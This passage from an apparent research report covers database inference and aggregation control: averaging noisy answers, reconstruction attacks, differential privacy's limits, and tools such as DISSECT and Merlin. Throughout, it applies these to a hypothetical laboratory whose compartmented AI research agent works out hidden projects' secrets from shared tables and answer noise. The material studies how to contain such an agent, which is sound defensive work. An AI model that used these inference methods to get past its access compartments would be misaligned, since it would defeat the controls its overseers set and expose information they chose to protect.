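Ashby and colleagues thought these methods worked well for data that didn't change, especially when users only wanted statistics. They were more cautious about live databases, where the errors would also mislead people who needed correct records, and where altering the data might take too long. A multilevel database could give LOW users a cleaned copy, but automatic updates to that copy could serve as a covert channel, so a trusted program would have to recreate it from time to time.

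### Errors that cancel out

Suppose the laboratory rounds every total in its compute ledger to the nearest ten thousand chip-hours, and the agent asks about two hidden projects at a time. It sees 70 thousand for T6 and T8, 80 thousand for T6 and T10, and 50 thousand for T8 and T10. The exact totals are 70, 75 and 45 thousand. The agent estimates T6's usage as (70 + 80 − 50) / 2 = 50 thousand. Each total is off by at most 5 thousand, so T6 used between 42.5 and 57.5 thousand. Under its earlier assumptions, the agent can still conclude that the Architecture team saved about three quarters of the usual computing on M31.

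Cynthia Dwork notes in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that if the system adds a fresh random error to each answer, a user can reduce the error by repeating the query and averaging the results. If the errors have a standard deviation of 20 thousand chip-hours, the average of 400 answers would typically be off by only 1 thousand.

The system could store its first answer and repeat it. In a rich query language, however, users can phrase the same question in many ways, and no program can always tell whether two queries are equivalent. The ledger is small enough for the system to compare the lists of projects directly, but the agent can still reduce the noise by averaging answers to different questions. The five hidden projects other than T6 form 26 groups of two or more. For each group, the agent can ask for the total with T6 and without it, then subtract, much as in a tracker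 attack. Each subtraction estimates T6's usage with a standard deviation of about 28 thousand, and the average of all 26 has a standard deviation of about 5.5 thousand.

### Rebuilding a table from noisy counts

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large the errors must be to prevent such attacks in general. They considered a table of n records, each with a secret value of 0 or 1. The attacker can select any group of records by their other fields and ask how many have a 1. The system may change each answer by up to E.

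In their first attack, the attacker asks for the count of every possible group, which takes 2ⁿ queries. The attacker then goes through every possible column of n zeros and ones and discards any column whose count for some group differs from the system's answer by more than E. The true column is never discarded, so at least one is left. The attacker picks any remaining column, which differs from the true one in at most 4E places.

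The proof uses two groups of records, those whose true value is 0 and those whose true value is 1. The attacker doesn't know which records are in which group, but has asked about every possible group, including these two. The true count for the first group is 0, so the system's answer is at most E. The surviving column's count is within E of that answer, so the column has at most 2E ones in this group, all of them mistakes. By the same argument, the column has at most 2E mistaken zeros in the second group.

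If every answer is off by at most 5% of n, the attacker recovers at least 80% of the secret values. But the attack would require about 10³⁰ queries for even 100 records. Dinur and Nissim's second attack is practical, although it needs more accurate answers. The attacker queries about n(log n)² randomly chosen groups and succeeds if the errors are well below the square root of n. Linear programming finds values between 0 and 1 that fit the answers, and the attacker then rounds each value to 0 or 1.

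This works because a wrong column's counts on random groups rarely match the true column's. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains that if two columns differ in d places, their counts for some of the groups will differ by roughly √d or more. Errors much smaller than √n can't hide a difference that large when d is a sizeable share of n.

Later researchers reduced the number of queries. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* describes a 2008 version of the attack by Dwork and Sergey Yekhanin that uses 2n carefully chosen queries and takes on the order of n log n steps. If every answer is within αn of the true answer, the attacker gets at most a fraction 16α²n of the values wrong.

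Suppose the laboratory keeps a shared table of 10,000 experiment runs by the six hidden projects, and one column records whether each run beat its baseline. The agent may see only counts, and the system changes each count by up to 7. The job schedule gives every run's project, cluster and start time, so the agent can write a condition that selects any group of runs. With α at 0.0007, the agent would be able to reconstruct the column after 20,000 queries with at most 784 of the 10,000 results wrong.

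The square root of n matters because it is also about the size of ordinary sampling error. If the records are a random sample from a larger population, a count is already uncertain by about that much, and statisticians would like any added error to be smaller. Dinur and Nissim showed that a system can't keep the added error that small and also safely answer a large number of arbitrary queries. The attack works even if the system makes more than a fifth of its answers wildly wrong, provided the rest are accurate enough.

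A blurred public table cannot protect the underlying records and also give very accurate answers to every count a user might later want, because an attacker could use those answers to reconstruct the records. In 2018 the Census Bureau ran its own reconstruction attack, and Cohen and colleagues report that the result led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census.

A system can block reconstruction and still be unsafe. For example, if it answers every query from the same random half of the records and scales up the result, nobody can rebuild three quarters of the table, but the answers may expose everyone in that half.

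### Differential privacy

Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a stricter standard in 2006, which limits how much the answers may depend on any one record. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, defines it for a procedure K that makes random choices when it answers. K gives ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one record, and any set S of possible outputs:

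Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

If ε is 0, the answers don't depend on the data. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. Dwork usually thinks of ε as 0.01 or 0.1, and sometimes as ln 2 or ln 3.

A survey about an embarrassing habit can meet this standard by having each person flip a coin in private. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second flip. Someone with the habit says yes with probability 3/4, and someone without it says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A single answer doesn't prove whether that person has the habit, but a researcher can still estimate how common it is.

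A database that holds the true records can be more accurate. One record changes a count by at most 1, so the system adds a random error drawn from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 14 when ε = 0.1, whether the table has a thousand records or a million.

For sums, the error has to be large enough to hide the most that any one record could contribute, which makes the method useless for the compute ledger. If the laboratory caps each project at 150 thousand chip-hours a month, the errors would have a standard deviation of about 212 thousand even with ε = 1, which is more than the 195 thousand that the whole South cluster used in October.

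For large tables, the definition avoids two problems with auditing. The guarantee holds whatever the user already knows, so nobody has to list the user's outside knowledge. The system also sets a limit on total ε, called a privacy budget, and can refuse further queries once the user has reached it. The refusal depends on how much the user has asked, so it reveals nothing about the records.

The guarantee covers only the answers, but software can reveal information in other ways. Boenisch and colleagues attacked a differentially private query tool released by Uber. They wrote queries that made the database attempt an impossible calculation, such as the square root of a negative number, only if a particular person had a particular disease, so an error message revealed the diagnosis. They recovered millions of values exactly while using a total ε below 1. Research agents routinely see error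 messages, so a laboratory that used such a tool would have to control those messages as well as the answers.

### Adding up over queries and records

Two rules describe how the guarantee weakens. Under composition, k analyses that each satisfy ε-differential privacy together satisfy kε-differential privacy. Under group privacy, if two datasets differ in c records, the probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^(cε). The table below uses ε = 0.1 for each query.

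| Case | Exponent | Largest change in any probability |
|---|---|---|
| One record, one query | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| A family of four, one query | 0.4 | 1.5 times |
| One record, 20 queries | 2 | 7.4 times |
| 200 records, one query | 20 | About 485 million times |

To keep the total privacy loss at 0.1 over 20 counts, the system must add 20 times as much error to each, which raises the standard deviation from 14 to about 283. Some sets of counts need less error. For example, the agent may ask how many runs beat their baseline in each of the six hidden projects. Removing one run changes at most one of these counts, so the system can release all six with a standard deviation of 14 each, the same as for a single count.

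For very large batches, Dwork and colleagues analyse a method that adds normally distributed errors and meets a variant of the definition. With a standard deviation of 1,000 on each answer, the laboratory could answer all 20,000 queries about its 10,000 runs. If two versions of the table differed in one run, no test on the answers could identify the real one more than 53% of the time. The counts would still be accurate enough for broad questions about the whole table, but not for those about small groups.

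### A method is not a record

Differential privacy is designed to hide what one record contributes while revealing patterns that hold across many records. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) illustrates this with Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen whether or not she took part, so the harm came from the finding rather than her record. Dwork and Moni Naor had proved that no useful database can prevent every such harm, and differential privacy doesn't attempt to. Dwork and colleagues explicitly don't count learning such a correlation as an attack on privacy.

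A laboratory may need to keep the finding itself secret. A training technique is a change that improves results in run after run, so it is the same kind of pattern as the link between smoking and cancer. The laboratory usually wants to keep the agent from learning that something T6 is doing works, and doesn't care whether it learns the outcome of run 4,817.

Suppose T6 made 200 runs in October, all with its new attention design, and 160 of them beat their baseline. Elsewhere in the laboratory, only about one run in five beats its baseline, so 200 ordinary runs would produce about 40 successes. The agent asks for the number of October successes in each hidden project, and the system answers with noise set by ε = 0.1. T6's figure comes back as 160, give or take 14. The noise hides the result of each run, but the agent can still see that T6 has found something that works.

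The group bound for these 200 records is e²⁰, so the guarantee allows an answer to be about 485 million times more likely with the technique's runs in the table than without them, which is no protection. This is only an upper limit, and the answer could reveal much less. But an answer of 160 is e¹², or about 163,000, times more likely if the true count is 160 than if it is 40, so one query is enough to distinguish the two counts.

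The bound also weakens as a technique becomes more successful. A design that failed in its first three runs appears in three records, and with ε = 0.1 its group factor is only about 1.35. If the design works, the team runs it hundreds of times and other teams adopt it, so the number of records keeps growing. Differential privacy therefore best protects the ideas a laboratory has abandoned, which can be worth hiding from a rival but are rarely what the laboratory most wants to protect.

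### Larger errors, larger units and fewer queries

A defender of the method could reply that the laboratory chose the wrong settings. It could give coarser answers, protect whole projects instead of single runs, or allow fewer queries.

Sufficiently coarse answers would work, but they would be useless to everyone. To bring the factor for 200 records down to 1.1, the laboratory would have to set ε to 0.0005 for each record, which would produce errors with a standard deviation of about 2,800. If one run in five succeeds, the whole table contains only about 2,000 successes.

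Changing the unit of protection addresses the problem more directly. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, treats the unit as part of the definition of differential privacy. Under what NIST calls event-level privacy, neighbouring databases differ in one event, such as a transaction or a row. The laboratory could instead treat two databases as neighbours if they differ in all the runs of one project. T6's 200 runs would then count as one unit, and the factor of 1.1 would cover all of them.

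This is the best version of the reply, and it would suit an organisation with thousands of projects. If a computing company asked how many of its 10,000 customers' projects had beaten their baselines, each project would change the count by at most 1, and an error of 14 would hardly matter. The laboratory has only six hidden projects, and if one of them may have up to 2,000 runs, the errors must be large enough to hide that many. Even with ε = 1, that means a standard deviation of about 2,800 again. An answer that barely depends on any one of six projects can't reveal much about the six together. Protection by project also weakens when several teams use the same technique, because a design used by three teams appears in three of the protected units.

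Allowing fewer queries is worthwhile because rebuilding the table of runs takes thousands of them, so a limit of 100 would stop the agent from doing it. The limit wouldn't hide T6's success, which the agent learned from its first query.

Most of what the agent reads isn't numerical, and adding a random error to a training script would break it. The exponential mechanism is a differentially private method for outputs such as text or strategies. It scores every candidate output by how useful it is for the data, then picks one at random, strongly favouring high scores. The laboratory would need a list of candidates and a score that no single record could change much. If it used this method to recommend a training recipe, and 200 runs supported T6's design, the mechanism would probably select T6's design.

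Differential privacy suits the laboratory's data about people. Suppose T8, which trains models on human preferences, has ratings from 50,000 people, one from each. The agent in the Data compartment wants to know how many of them preferred shorter answers. With ε = 0.1, the Post-training team could give a count accurate to within a few dozen, and the agent would learn almost nothing about any one person's rating. But if the preference for shorter answers were the discovery T8 wanted to keep secret, the same count would reveal it.

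## Finding and closing inference channels

The controls described so far work on numbers and offer little protection when a LOW user works out how two ordinary rows are connected. Designers of multilevel databases tried to find such connections by studying how the tables were related, so that they could relabel some of the data before anyone used it. To automate this, they needed a precise definition of an inference channel.

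### Defining a channel

Ashby and colleagues collect the main definitions. In 1986 Denning proposed dividing the database into a VISIBLE set and an INVISIBLE set for each user. A third set, KNOWN, holds everything the user knows, from earlier answers or elsewhere. An inference problem exists if KNOWN and INVISIBLE overlap. The definition is clear, but it gives no method for working out what belongs in KNOWN.

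In 1984, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published a definition of the inference problem based on the reasoning itself. A set of facts is inferentially closed if it already contains everything that anyone could infer from its members. The database has an inference problem for a user with label L if the set of all answers that L dominates is not closed. This definition covers compartments as well as levels. If an agent with access only to the Data compartment can infer a fact in the Architecture compartment from Data files, its set of answers isn't closed, even though Architecture is not above Data.

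Goguen and Meseguer left open what "can infer" means, so a designer could use formal logic, statistics or some other set of rules. They noted that for most sets of rules worth using, a program can confirm an inference that exists but may run forever when there is none.

Both definitions treat inference as all or nothing. Denning and Matthew Morgenstern proposed a measure of degree. Write H(y) for the user's uncertainty about a protected fact y, in bits, and Hₓ(y) for the uncertainty that remains after the user sees x. Then:

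INFER(x → y) = (H(y) − Hₓ(y)) / H(y)

The result is 0 if x reveals nothing about y, and 1 if it reveals y completely. Suppose the agent in the Data compartment can think of eight equally likely subjects for project T7. That is 3 bits of uncertainty, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one of the eight. The agent then sees a new model that is much better with long documents, which leaves two equally likely subjects, or 1 bit. INFER is therefore (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3.

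Denning and Morgenstern recognised two drawbacks of this measure. It is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to determine how uncertain a user remains. The measure also ignores how much work the inference takes. For example, an encrypted message usually determines the original text, because someone could try every key, so INFER is 1 even if doing so is impractical.

The measure can also give the same score to very different risks, because it is a proportion. Narrowing 1,024 possibilities to 32 gets a score of 1/2, and so does narrowing four to two. But the user's chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 32 in the first case and 1 in 2 in the second.

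Morgenstern used INFER to define the sphere of influence of a set of data, which is everything a user could infer from it. A security officer would choose a threshold for how much an inference must reveal to count. At a threshold of one half, T7's subject would fall within the sphere of the agent's files. Morgenstern's method finds the channel responsible by working backwards from the HIGH fact to the LOW or incomparable data that contribute to it. In the 1992 IFIP proceedings, researchers at SRI International found this approach theoretically appealing but impractical for realistic problems.

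### Proofs, assumptions and likelihoods

The SRI researchers divided inference channels into three kinds, according to the reasoning that leads from the LOW data to the HIGH fact.

In a deductive channel, LOW users can prove a HIGH fact from LOW data. SRI counted this as a breach only if someone had deliberately protected that fact. For example, a company president's $2 million salary may be Secret. That salary implies that the president earns more than $50,000, but LOW users could reasonably conclude that anyway.

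An abductive channel also needs an assumption. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel give an example in the workshop volume edited by Burns. In their design, only a Secret table matches employees with salaries. If the designer adds each employee's start date to the salary table, anyone who remembers when a colleague joined can look for salaries with that date, even though the date itself isn't sensitive. If only one or two rows match, that person learns the colleague's salary or narrows it to two without seeing the Secret table. Moving the dates to the employee table solves the problem.

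SRI had a theorem prover that could search for such channels. When the program couldn't prove a statement, it could assume it, but each assumption carried a penalty. The higher the penalty, the more the search favored long arguments with few assumptions over short ones with more. The security manager would then judge whether LOW users were likely to know what the program had assumed.

In a probabilistic channel, LOW data raise the probability of a HIGH fact above an acceptable limit. For example, an aircraft's range, payload and departure airfield may leave only a few possible destinations. Ford Aerospace had proposed estimating such risks with Bayesian probability, but the SRI researchers objected that this required many probabilities that were hard to estimate. They preferred a method that lets an analyst assign a belief to a group of airports without dividing it among them.

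SRI expected deductive channels to be fairly rare and easy to find, and the other two kinds to be more common and harder to find. The agent's conclusion that model M31 came from project T6 relies on an abductive channel, because the agent has to assume that the laboratory tests models soon after training them.

### Second paths between tables

Most of the programs researchers built looked for a narrower kind of channel that they could detect from the structure of the tables. Many of these channels depend on functional dependencies, in which one column determines another. Column X determines column Y if rows with the same value of X always have the same value of Y. For example, suppose a company labels salaries HIGH and ranks LOW, but everyone of the same rank earns the same amount. An employee can then infer from their own salary what every colleague of the same rank earns. Tzong-An Su and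 Gultekin Özsoyoğlu showed that a designer can remove such channels by making the labels consistent with the dependencies, which here means labelling ranks at least as high as salaries.

Dependencies can also form a chain across several tables. Ashby and colleagues use the example of a fictional contractor, Acme Technology Company. Its projects and clients are both LOW, but the link between a project and its client is HIGH, so Acme stores that link in a separate table. Suppose Acme also keeps a table of the passes its employees hold for clients' sites.

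| Table | Columns | Example row | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Project, client | P20, C3 | HIGH |
| Projects | Project, leader | P20, 212 | LOW |
| Site passes | Employee, client | 212, C3 | LOW |

A LOW user can't read the contracts table. But the project leader and the pass holder are both foreign keys into Acme's employee table, so the user can join the two LOW tables. Employee 212 leads project P20 and has a pass for client C3. If each project has one leader and each leader visits one client, the user has found P20's client. If employee 212 has passes for three clients, the user has three candidates.

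In the IFIP proceedings, Leonard Binns gave a formal test for these second paths. A path is a chain of joins between two columns that never uses the same table or column twice. Its label consists of the highest level of any table on the path and the compartments of all those tables. A database has a potential inference problem if two paths connect the same two columns but have different labels. At Acme, the path through the contracts table is labeled HIGH and the path through the leader is labeled LOW.

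A second path may reveal only part of a fact. In one of Binns's examples, an employee's pay grade is classified Confidential to hide the employee's salary. Unclassified tables list each employee's job, the minimum grade for each job and the salary for each grade. A user can therefore work out the least an employee could earn.

The test can also raise false alarms. If Acme's second table listed employees' clients from earlier jobs, it would connect the same columns without revealing who was paying for P20. Someone who understands the data has to decide whether the two paths mean the same thing.

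Binns suggested ways to reduce the number of paths to check. A program could estimate the probability that each step identifies the next value, multiply these probabilities and ignore paths below a threshold. Three steps at 90% each would give about 73%. The program could also ignore long paths, because people are less likely to notice them. Ignoring long paths would be unsafe with an AI agent, which can work through every possible join among a few dozen tables.

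### A second path in the laboratory

The same kind of path connects the laboratory's models to its projects. Suppose the laboratory classifies the link between a model and the project that trained it as HIGH. The agent can't read the Architecture team's files, which contain this link for M31, but it can repeat its earlier inference from two of the shared tables.

| Step | Source | What the agent learns |
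|---|---|---|
| From model to test date | Evaluation results | The laboratory tested M31 on 14 October |
| From test date to training job | Job schedule | One training job ended in the previous few days |
| From training job to project | Job schedule | The job belonged to T6 |

No foreign key connects the first table to the second, so a program that followed only foreign keys would miss this path. A program that looked for columns holding the same type of value would find that both tables contain dates. But matching the dates exactly would fail, because T6's job didn't end on the day of the test, so the program would also need the rule that tests follow soon after training.

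How much the path reveals depends on that month's records. Suppose the agent initially thinks all six hidden projects are equally likely to have trained M31, which is about 2.58 bits of uncertainty. With only one recent job to choose from, INFER is 1 if the rule always holds. If three of the hidden projects had finished training that week, about 1.58 bits would remain and INFER would be about 0.39.

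### DISSECT, Merlin and the MITRE controller

SRI built a tool called DISSECT to check a database's design before anyone loaded data into it. The process had five steps:

1. The designer entered the definitions of the tables, including their columns, keys and labels.
2. DISSECT looked for tables connected by both a HIGH link and a chain of LOW links.
3. It also looked for columns that the designer had declared to hold the same type of value, since a user might join tables on them.
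4. For each suspicious pair of paths, it produced a condition that would remove the problem if the labels met it.
5. The designer decided which pairs mattered, then changed the labels by hand or let DISSECT raise them.

The SRI researchers chose to analyse the design because it changes much less often than the data. Their paper shows how the tool would work on a table of flights and a table of missions, both Unclassified. The link between a flight's departure time and destination and its mission is sensitive, but a user can find it by joining the tables on flight number. The designer therefore makes the mission table Secret. But an Unclassified table still lists each flight's cargo, which may suggest the mission. The table definitions don't show this connection, so SRI planned for DISSECT to prompt the designer about such connections.

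The finished prototype covered less than this plan. According to Ashby and colleagues, it found the two kinds of connection in steps 2 and 3, using only a limited set of outside facts and assumptions. After the designer assigned a penalty to each label change, it could also choose which labels to raise to close these channels with the lowest penalty. It missed channels that depended on the values in the tables.

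Thomas Hinke and Harry Delugach, who designed AERIE at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, wanted a program that would start from a sensitive target instead of the database tables and look for facts that could reveal it. In one example, the target is the existence of a construction project. The program stores the general knowledge that construction involves digging, that digging uses buckets and that a backhoe has a bucket. If an equipment maker's database shows an order for a backhoe from Bridgeport, California, the program infers that there is a construction project there.

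Hinke and Delugach saw that a program could easily infer too much this way. Construction projects cost money, employ people and have a location, but so do sports events and newspapers. The program needed to look for features that set construction apart, such as digging.

The project's detection tool, Merlin, took a simpler approach, using functional dependencies to look for second paths in the table definitions. It adapted a standard test that database designers use to check that they can split a table and rejoin the pieces correctly. Merlin could find a second path between two columns and sort such paths by label. But it was known to miss genuine inferences, and because it didn't look at the data, it couldn't have found the order from Bridgeport. The team built another program, Genie, to create realistic test data by simulating the activities of a small invented world.

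MITRE's controller worked while people used the database. When a user sent a query, a program called the Constraint Processor checked a list of security constraints, the rows the user had already received and a store of outside knowledge. It then rewrote the query so the answer wouldn't complete a forbidden combination, and could also remove material from the answer. At Acme, for example, a user who had already seen that employee 212 led P20 might ask for all site passes. The controller could add a condition to exclude 212's pass.

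Checking every constraint at every query could slow the system down, so MITRE moved some of the work to two other programs, one that labelled data as it entered the database and one that suggested minimum labels during design. The controller could consider a user's history, which DISSECT and Merlin could not. But it depended on its constraints and stored knowledge, so it would have released 212's pass if nobody had recorded that the project–client link was HIGH and that passes could reveal it.

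### Channels in the data

Some inferences depend on patterns in the rows that don't appear in the table definitions. UC Davis' *Inference Detection in Database Systems* points out that a job title doesn't generally determine a salary, since two vice-presidents may earn different amounts, but it may for lower-ranking jobs. The university's researchers developed methods to detect five types of inference by examining both users' queries and the tables returned. They didn't try to find every inference, but hoped to make attackers send more queries, which other software might then flag as unusual.

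Hinke had combined both approaches at the contractor TRW. A program there looked for possible paths in the table definitions, then periodically ran queries to check whether any rows completed them. If any did, the program recorded this in an audit trail, and a security officer could relabel the data.

In 1994, Donald Marks proposed another method, which checks the data for patterns that could reveal HIGH values. If a chain of reasoning always leads from one set of LOW values to a HIGH value, every row with those LOW values must also have that HIGH value. If the data lack this pattern, no such chain exists, even one that uses outside knowledge. The system therefore only has to compare the LOW and HIGH values, without reconstructing the reasoning that connects them. The drawback is that a pattern may be a coincidence.

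Such coincidences are common in the laboratory's table of ten projects. T6, which is about attention, is the only Architecture project on the South cluster, so every Architecture project on South is about attention. Marks's test would flag the cluster and compartment columns as a possible way to learn T6's subject, although nobody could infer the subject from those columns. The test would be more useful on a table of 10,000 experiment runs.

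### Raising labels

The usual way to close a channel was to raise the label of something on the LOW path. Acme could label the project leaders HIGH, but then LOW employees wouldn't know whom to call about a project. It could label the site passes HIGH, but the people who arrange visits might need to see them. Sometimes raising a label isn't an option, because the information is already public or the law requires its release.

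Choosing which links to raise gets harder when paths overlap. Suppose one LOW path uses links a and b, a second uses b and c, and a third uses c and d. Raising b and c closes all three, but so does raising b and d, or a and c. The best choice depends on who needs each link. With 30 links, there are about a billion possible combinations.

Su and Özsoyoğlu proved that a version of this problem is NP-complete, like the problem of choosing which sums to answer. In their version, a column's label must be at least as high as that of any column it determines, and the designer wants to keep as much data as possible available to LOW users. NP-completeness matters for large databases, but the laboratory's three shared tables have only about ten columns, so a program could try all of the roughly 1,000 combinations. Estimating how much each change would disrupt research would take longer than running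 that search.

SRI's researchers planned to use rules of thumb. If the secret is a link between two things, the designer should give the link its own HIGH table, as Acme did. If the secret is a link between properties of one thing, the designer should separate and raise the properties that contribute most to the inference. A property that appears in several sensitive links is often the best one to raise.

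According to Chen, changing labels during design often classifies too much, so less data is available. Checking each query lets the system release more, particularly if it examines the actual data, but requires a lot of computation.

A repair can also create a new channel. When a designer raises a label to HIGH, LOW users may be able to infer the relabelled data from information that was harmless before. Suppose the laboratory hides the test dates in its evaluation results. The models still have consecutive numbers, and the Data compartment trained M30 and M32. If the agent knows that the laboratory tested those two on 11 and 16 October, it can infer that M31's test came in between. Because the dates are now HIGH, the order of the numbers reveals a HIGH fact and reopens the path to T6.

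The laboratory could give its models random numbers, but it would also have to publish results in batches, perhaps once a month, because an agent that checks the table every morning would otherwise see when M31 appeared. With monthly batches, the agent could only narrow M31 down to the jobs that might have finished in time for that month's tests. Batching resembles a method that Hale, Threet and Shenoi proposed in 1994 for approximate inferences, in which the system blurs data instead of hiding it. However, other teams might have to wait weeks to compare their models with M31.

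Binns suggested monitoring any possible path that a designer had to leave open. Whenever someone changed a table on the path, the database would check whether the rows now completed it. The system could warn a cleared officer but not a LOW user, since the warning would itself pass information down.

### What became of the tools

By 1996, SRI had finished and documented its work on DISSECT. The AERIE team planned to extend Merlin beyond functional dependencies and have it examine data as well as table definitions. MITRE was adapting its controller for databases spread across several computers. Ashby and colleagues reported that the multilevel databases then available couldn't solve the inference problem, and that no single tool could handle every type of inference.

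Marks wanted a common way to describe data, so that designers could describe a database once and apply several specialised tools to it. But the field had apparently not settled on a standard tool by 2005, when Chen compared methods of finding and removing channels and proposed two new methods.

### Finding paths without a fixed schema

DISSECT and Merlin needed a schema, which is a formal description of a database's tables, columns and links. The laboratory has one for its three shared tables, and searching them for second paths would take very little time. It has no schema for its notes, code or experiment logs. The agents may also create new kinds of records as they work, so the laboratory couldn't share SRI's assumption that the structure would rarely change.

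A language model could help by proposing paths. The laboratory would give it a list of protected links, such as the one between models and projects, along with descriptions and samples of everything the agent can read. The language model would suggest rules an agent might use, for example that a model's test usually comes less than a week after its training job ends. In DISSECT, the designer had to supply this knowledge.

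An ordinary program with access to the HIGH records could then test each rule. Suppose it applies the rule about test dates to the last 40 models from the hidden projects and identifies the right project for 30 of them. Random guessing among six projects would get about seven right, so the laboratory has found a real channel and knows how reliable it is. The laboratory can then test a repair by running the same program on a copy of the tables that gives only the month of each test.

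The language model doesn't have to be very reliable for this, because the program would reject its bad suggestions. The laboratory would remain exposed to any path the model didn't suggest. The laboratory would also have to keep the list of successful rules away from the agent, since the list would be a set of instructions for inferring secrets.

*Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) is about measuring and reducing what others can infer from public footprints. That problem is closer to operations security, the practice of denying outsiders clues about classified activities, than to database inference. Ashby and colleagues separate the two because, in a database, the person making the inference is an authorised user. For the laboratory, this work would be most relevant to limiting what a rival could infer from its papers and released code.

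Testing rules against past records works best for links that recur. The laboratory trains many models, so it can count how often the test date reveals the project. An algorithmic insight may appear only once, so there may be no earlier cases to compare with, for example, the note about whole books that hinted at T7's subject. A language model could still propose the connection, but someone cleared for both projects would have to judge how much the note reveals.

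## Collections more sensitive than their parts, and users who pool them

A designer who relabels data to close an inference channel knows which fact the new labels protect. But the people who write classification rules sometimes decide only that a collection is more sensitive than any item in it, which creates an aggregation problem. In 1987 Denning divided such collections into two kinds, later called data association and cardinal aggregation. By the 1990s, designers had a good solution only for data association.

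### Links and lists

In data association, the sensitive part is the link between two items, such as a name and a salary. The solution is to give the link its own HIGH table, as Acme did with its projects and clients, so that any answer that uses the link is automatically HIGH. In 1996, Ashby and colleagues considered this kind of aggregation solved, although the HIGH table protects the link only if no second path connects the same items.

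Cardinal aggregation involves many items of the same kind, so there is no link to remove. The usual example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, but Ashby and colleagues describe two others that show the difficulty better.

The US Army classified the full list of its organisations, although each entry was Unclassified, even if the organisation's mission was secret. The aim may have been to hide the Army's fighting strength, but a reader could estimate that from the combat units and some public knowledge of what such units can do. The communications units alone might also be enough. Limiting the number of entries a reader could see wouldn't reliably prevent either inference.

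The other example is a list of network outages. An attacker who knows about one or two broken circuits can't do much, but one who knows about all of them may find that the network temporarily depends on a single remaining connection.

In each case, someone has to decide how many items are too many. Suppose Acme wants to hide which critical technologies it works on, so it classifies the collected list of its employees' degrees. It is hard to say whether the degrees of ten employees, a tenth of the staff, or everyone on one project would reveal the secret. Ashby and colleagues found no formal method or tool for cardinal aggregation, only partial techniques.

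### Rules about quantity

Some organisations chose a fixed number of records above which a collection became more sensitive. At the 1991 workshop whose papers Burns edited, Vicky Ashby reported that in some Army systems up to five records were Unclassified and more than five were Secret. Any sum or average over more than five records was also Secret. This is the reverse of the size limits in statistical databases, which mainly block totals over small groups.

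One proposed fix was to let LOW users compute totals over at most five records at a time. That wouldn't achieve much by itself, because a user can add two five-record totals to get the total for ten. Other proposals were to turn off sums and averages, to allow only queries that an administrator had written in advance, or to raise an alarm when someone requested too many records. Some participants thought all these proposals missed the point, because the real secret was whatever a reader could infer from the records.

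According to Ashby and colleagues, Catherine Meadows went further in a position paper, arguing that cardinal aggregation policies are fundamentally unsound. There is a good case for this view, because if six records reveal a secret, five probably reveal most of it, and anyone who may read each record can eventually read them all.

Organisations kept such rules for practical reasons. An agency's staff have to give their telephone numbers to people without clearances, and a network operator can't treat every broken circuit as a secret. Ashby and colleagues trace most of these policies to the conflict between protecting information and working efficiently with outsiders. A limit on quantity seems defensible as a way to slow down someone collecting records, but not as a guarantee of stopping them.

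The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs how US agencies classify national security information, sets the government's general rule for compilations. An agency may classify a compilation of Unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. NASA restates the rule in *Compilation* (2013), part of the Code of Federal Regulations. The order appears to be still in force. ISOO, the office that oversees the classification system, still had the order's implementing directive on its website in August 2026, and there is no sign of a replacement.

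This test doesn't depend on the number of items. Whoever classifies the compilation has to identify what it reveals, which is what the critics at the workshop wanted. The laboratory's evaluation results and job schedule would meet a test of this kind, because neither table shows which project trained model M31 but together they link the model to T6. A rule that 300 rows of the job schedule are HIGH would not meet the test until someone worked out what those rows revealed.

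### Breaking up known combinations

Once someone has listed the sensitive combinations, a designer can often protect them all by raising the labels of a few items. T. Y. Lin developed a method for choosing those items. Ashby and colleagues give an example with ten items and four sensitive combinations, each of which is harmless if any one of its items is missing. Suppose the designer raises A and F to HIGH.

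| Sensitive combination | What LOW users can still read |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B, C |
| A, C, F | C |
| D, F, Y, Z | D, Y, Z |
| E, F, G, H | E, G, H |

LOW users can no longer complete any of the four combinations. Raising one item wouldn't be enough, because ABC and DFYZ have no item in common. F appears in three of the four, so the designer has to raise F and any one item from ABC. Ashby and colleagues mention C as an alternative to A, but B would also work. If people most need A and F, the designer can instead leave those two LOW and raise the other eight.

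Lin also considered what he called towers, in which a sensitive combination is part of an even more sensitive one. The laboratory has one. The evaluation results and the job schedule together reveal that T6 trained M31, and adding the South cluster's total from the ledger reveals that T6 also saved a lot of computing. The same two tables, combined with the note about whole books in T4's files, reveal the subject of T7. Hiding either the job schedule or the evaluation results from the Data compartment would break all three combinations, so the laboratory would have to decide which table the Data team could more easily do without.

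This method protects only the combinations on the list, and it works badly for cardinal aggregation. If every group of 301 from an agency's 1,000 telephone numbers is a sensitive combination, the agency would have to raise the classification of at least 700 numbers to break up all the groups.

### Caps for each user

An agency that wants to keep all 1,000 numbers in use can instead limit how many each person gets. Ashby and colleagues describe a version in which the agency divides the numbers into ten blocks of 100 and lets each user open at most three, so nobody can hold more than 300 numbers. This works on an ordinary database without security labels, but a user with three blocks can't look up a number in a fourth, even for a good reason. Administrators also have to rearrange the blocks as the data and the staff change.

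Another approach is to keep all the numbers HIGH and release them one at a time on request. Ashby and colleagues compare this to a telephone operator, who can check that a caller at least knows the employee's name and where they work. This approach becomes impractical when there are many requests.

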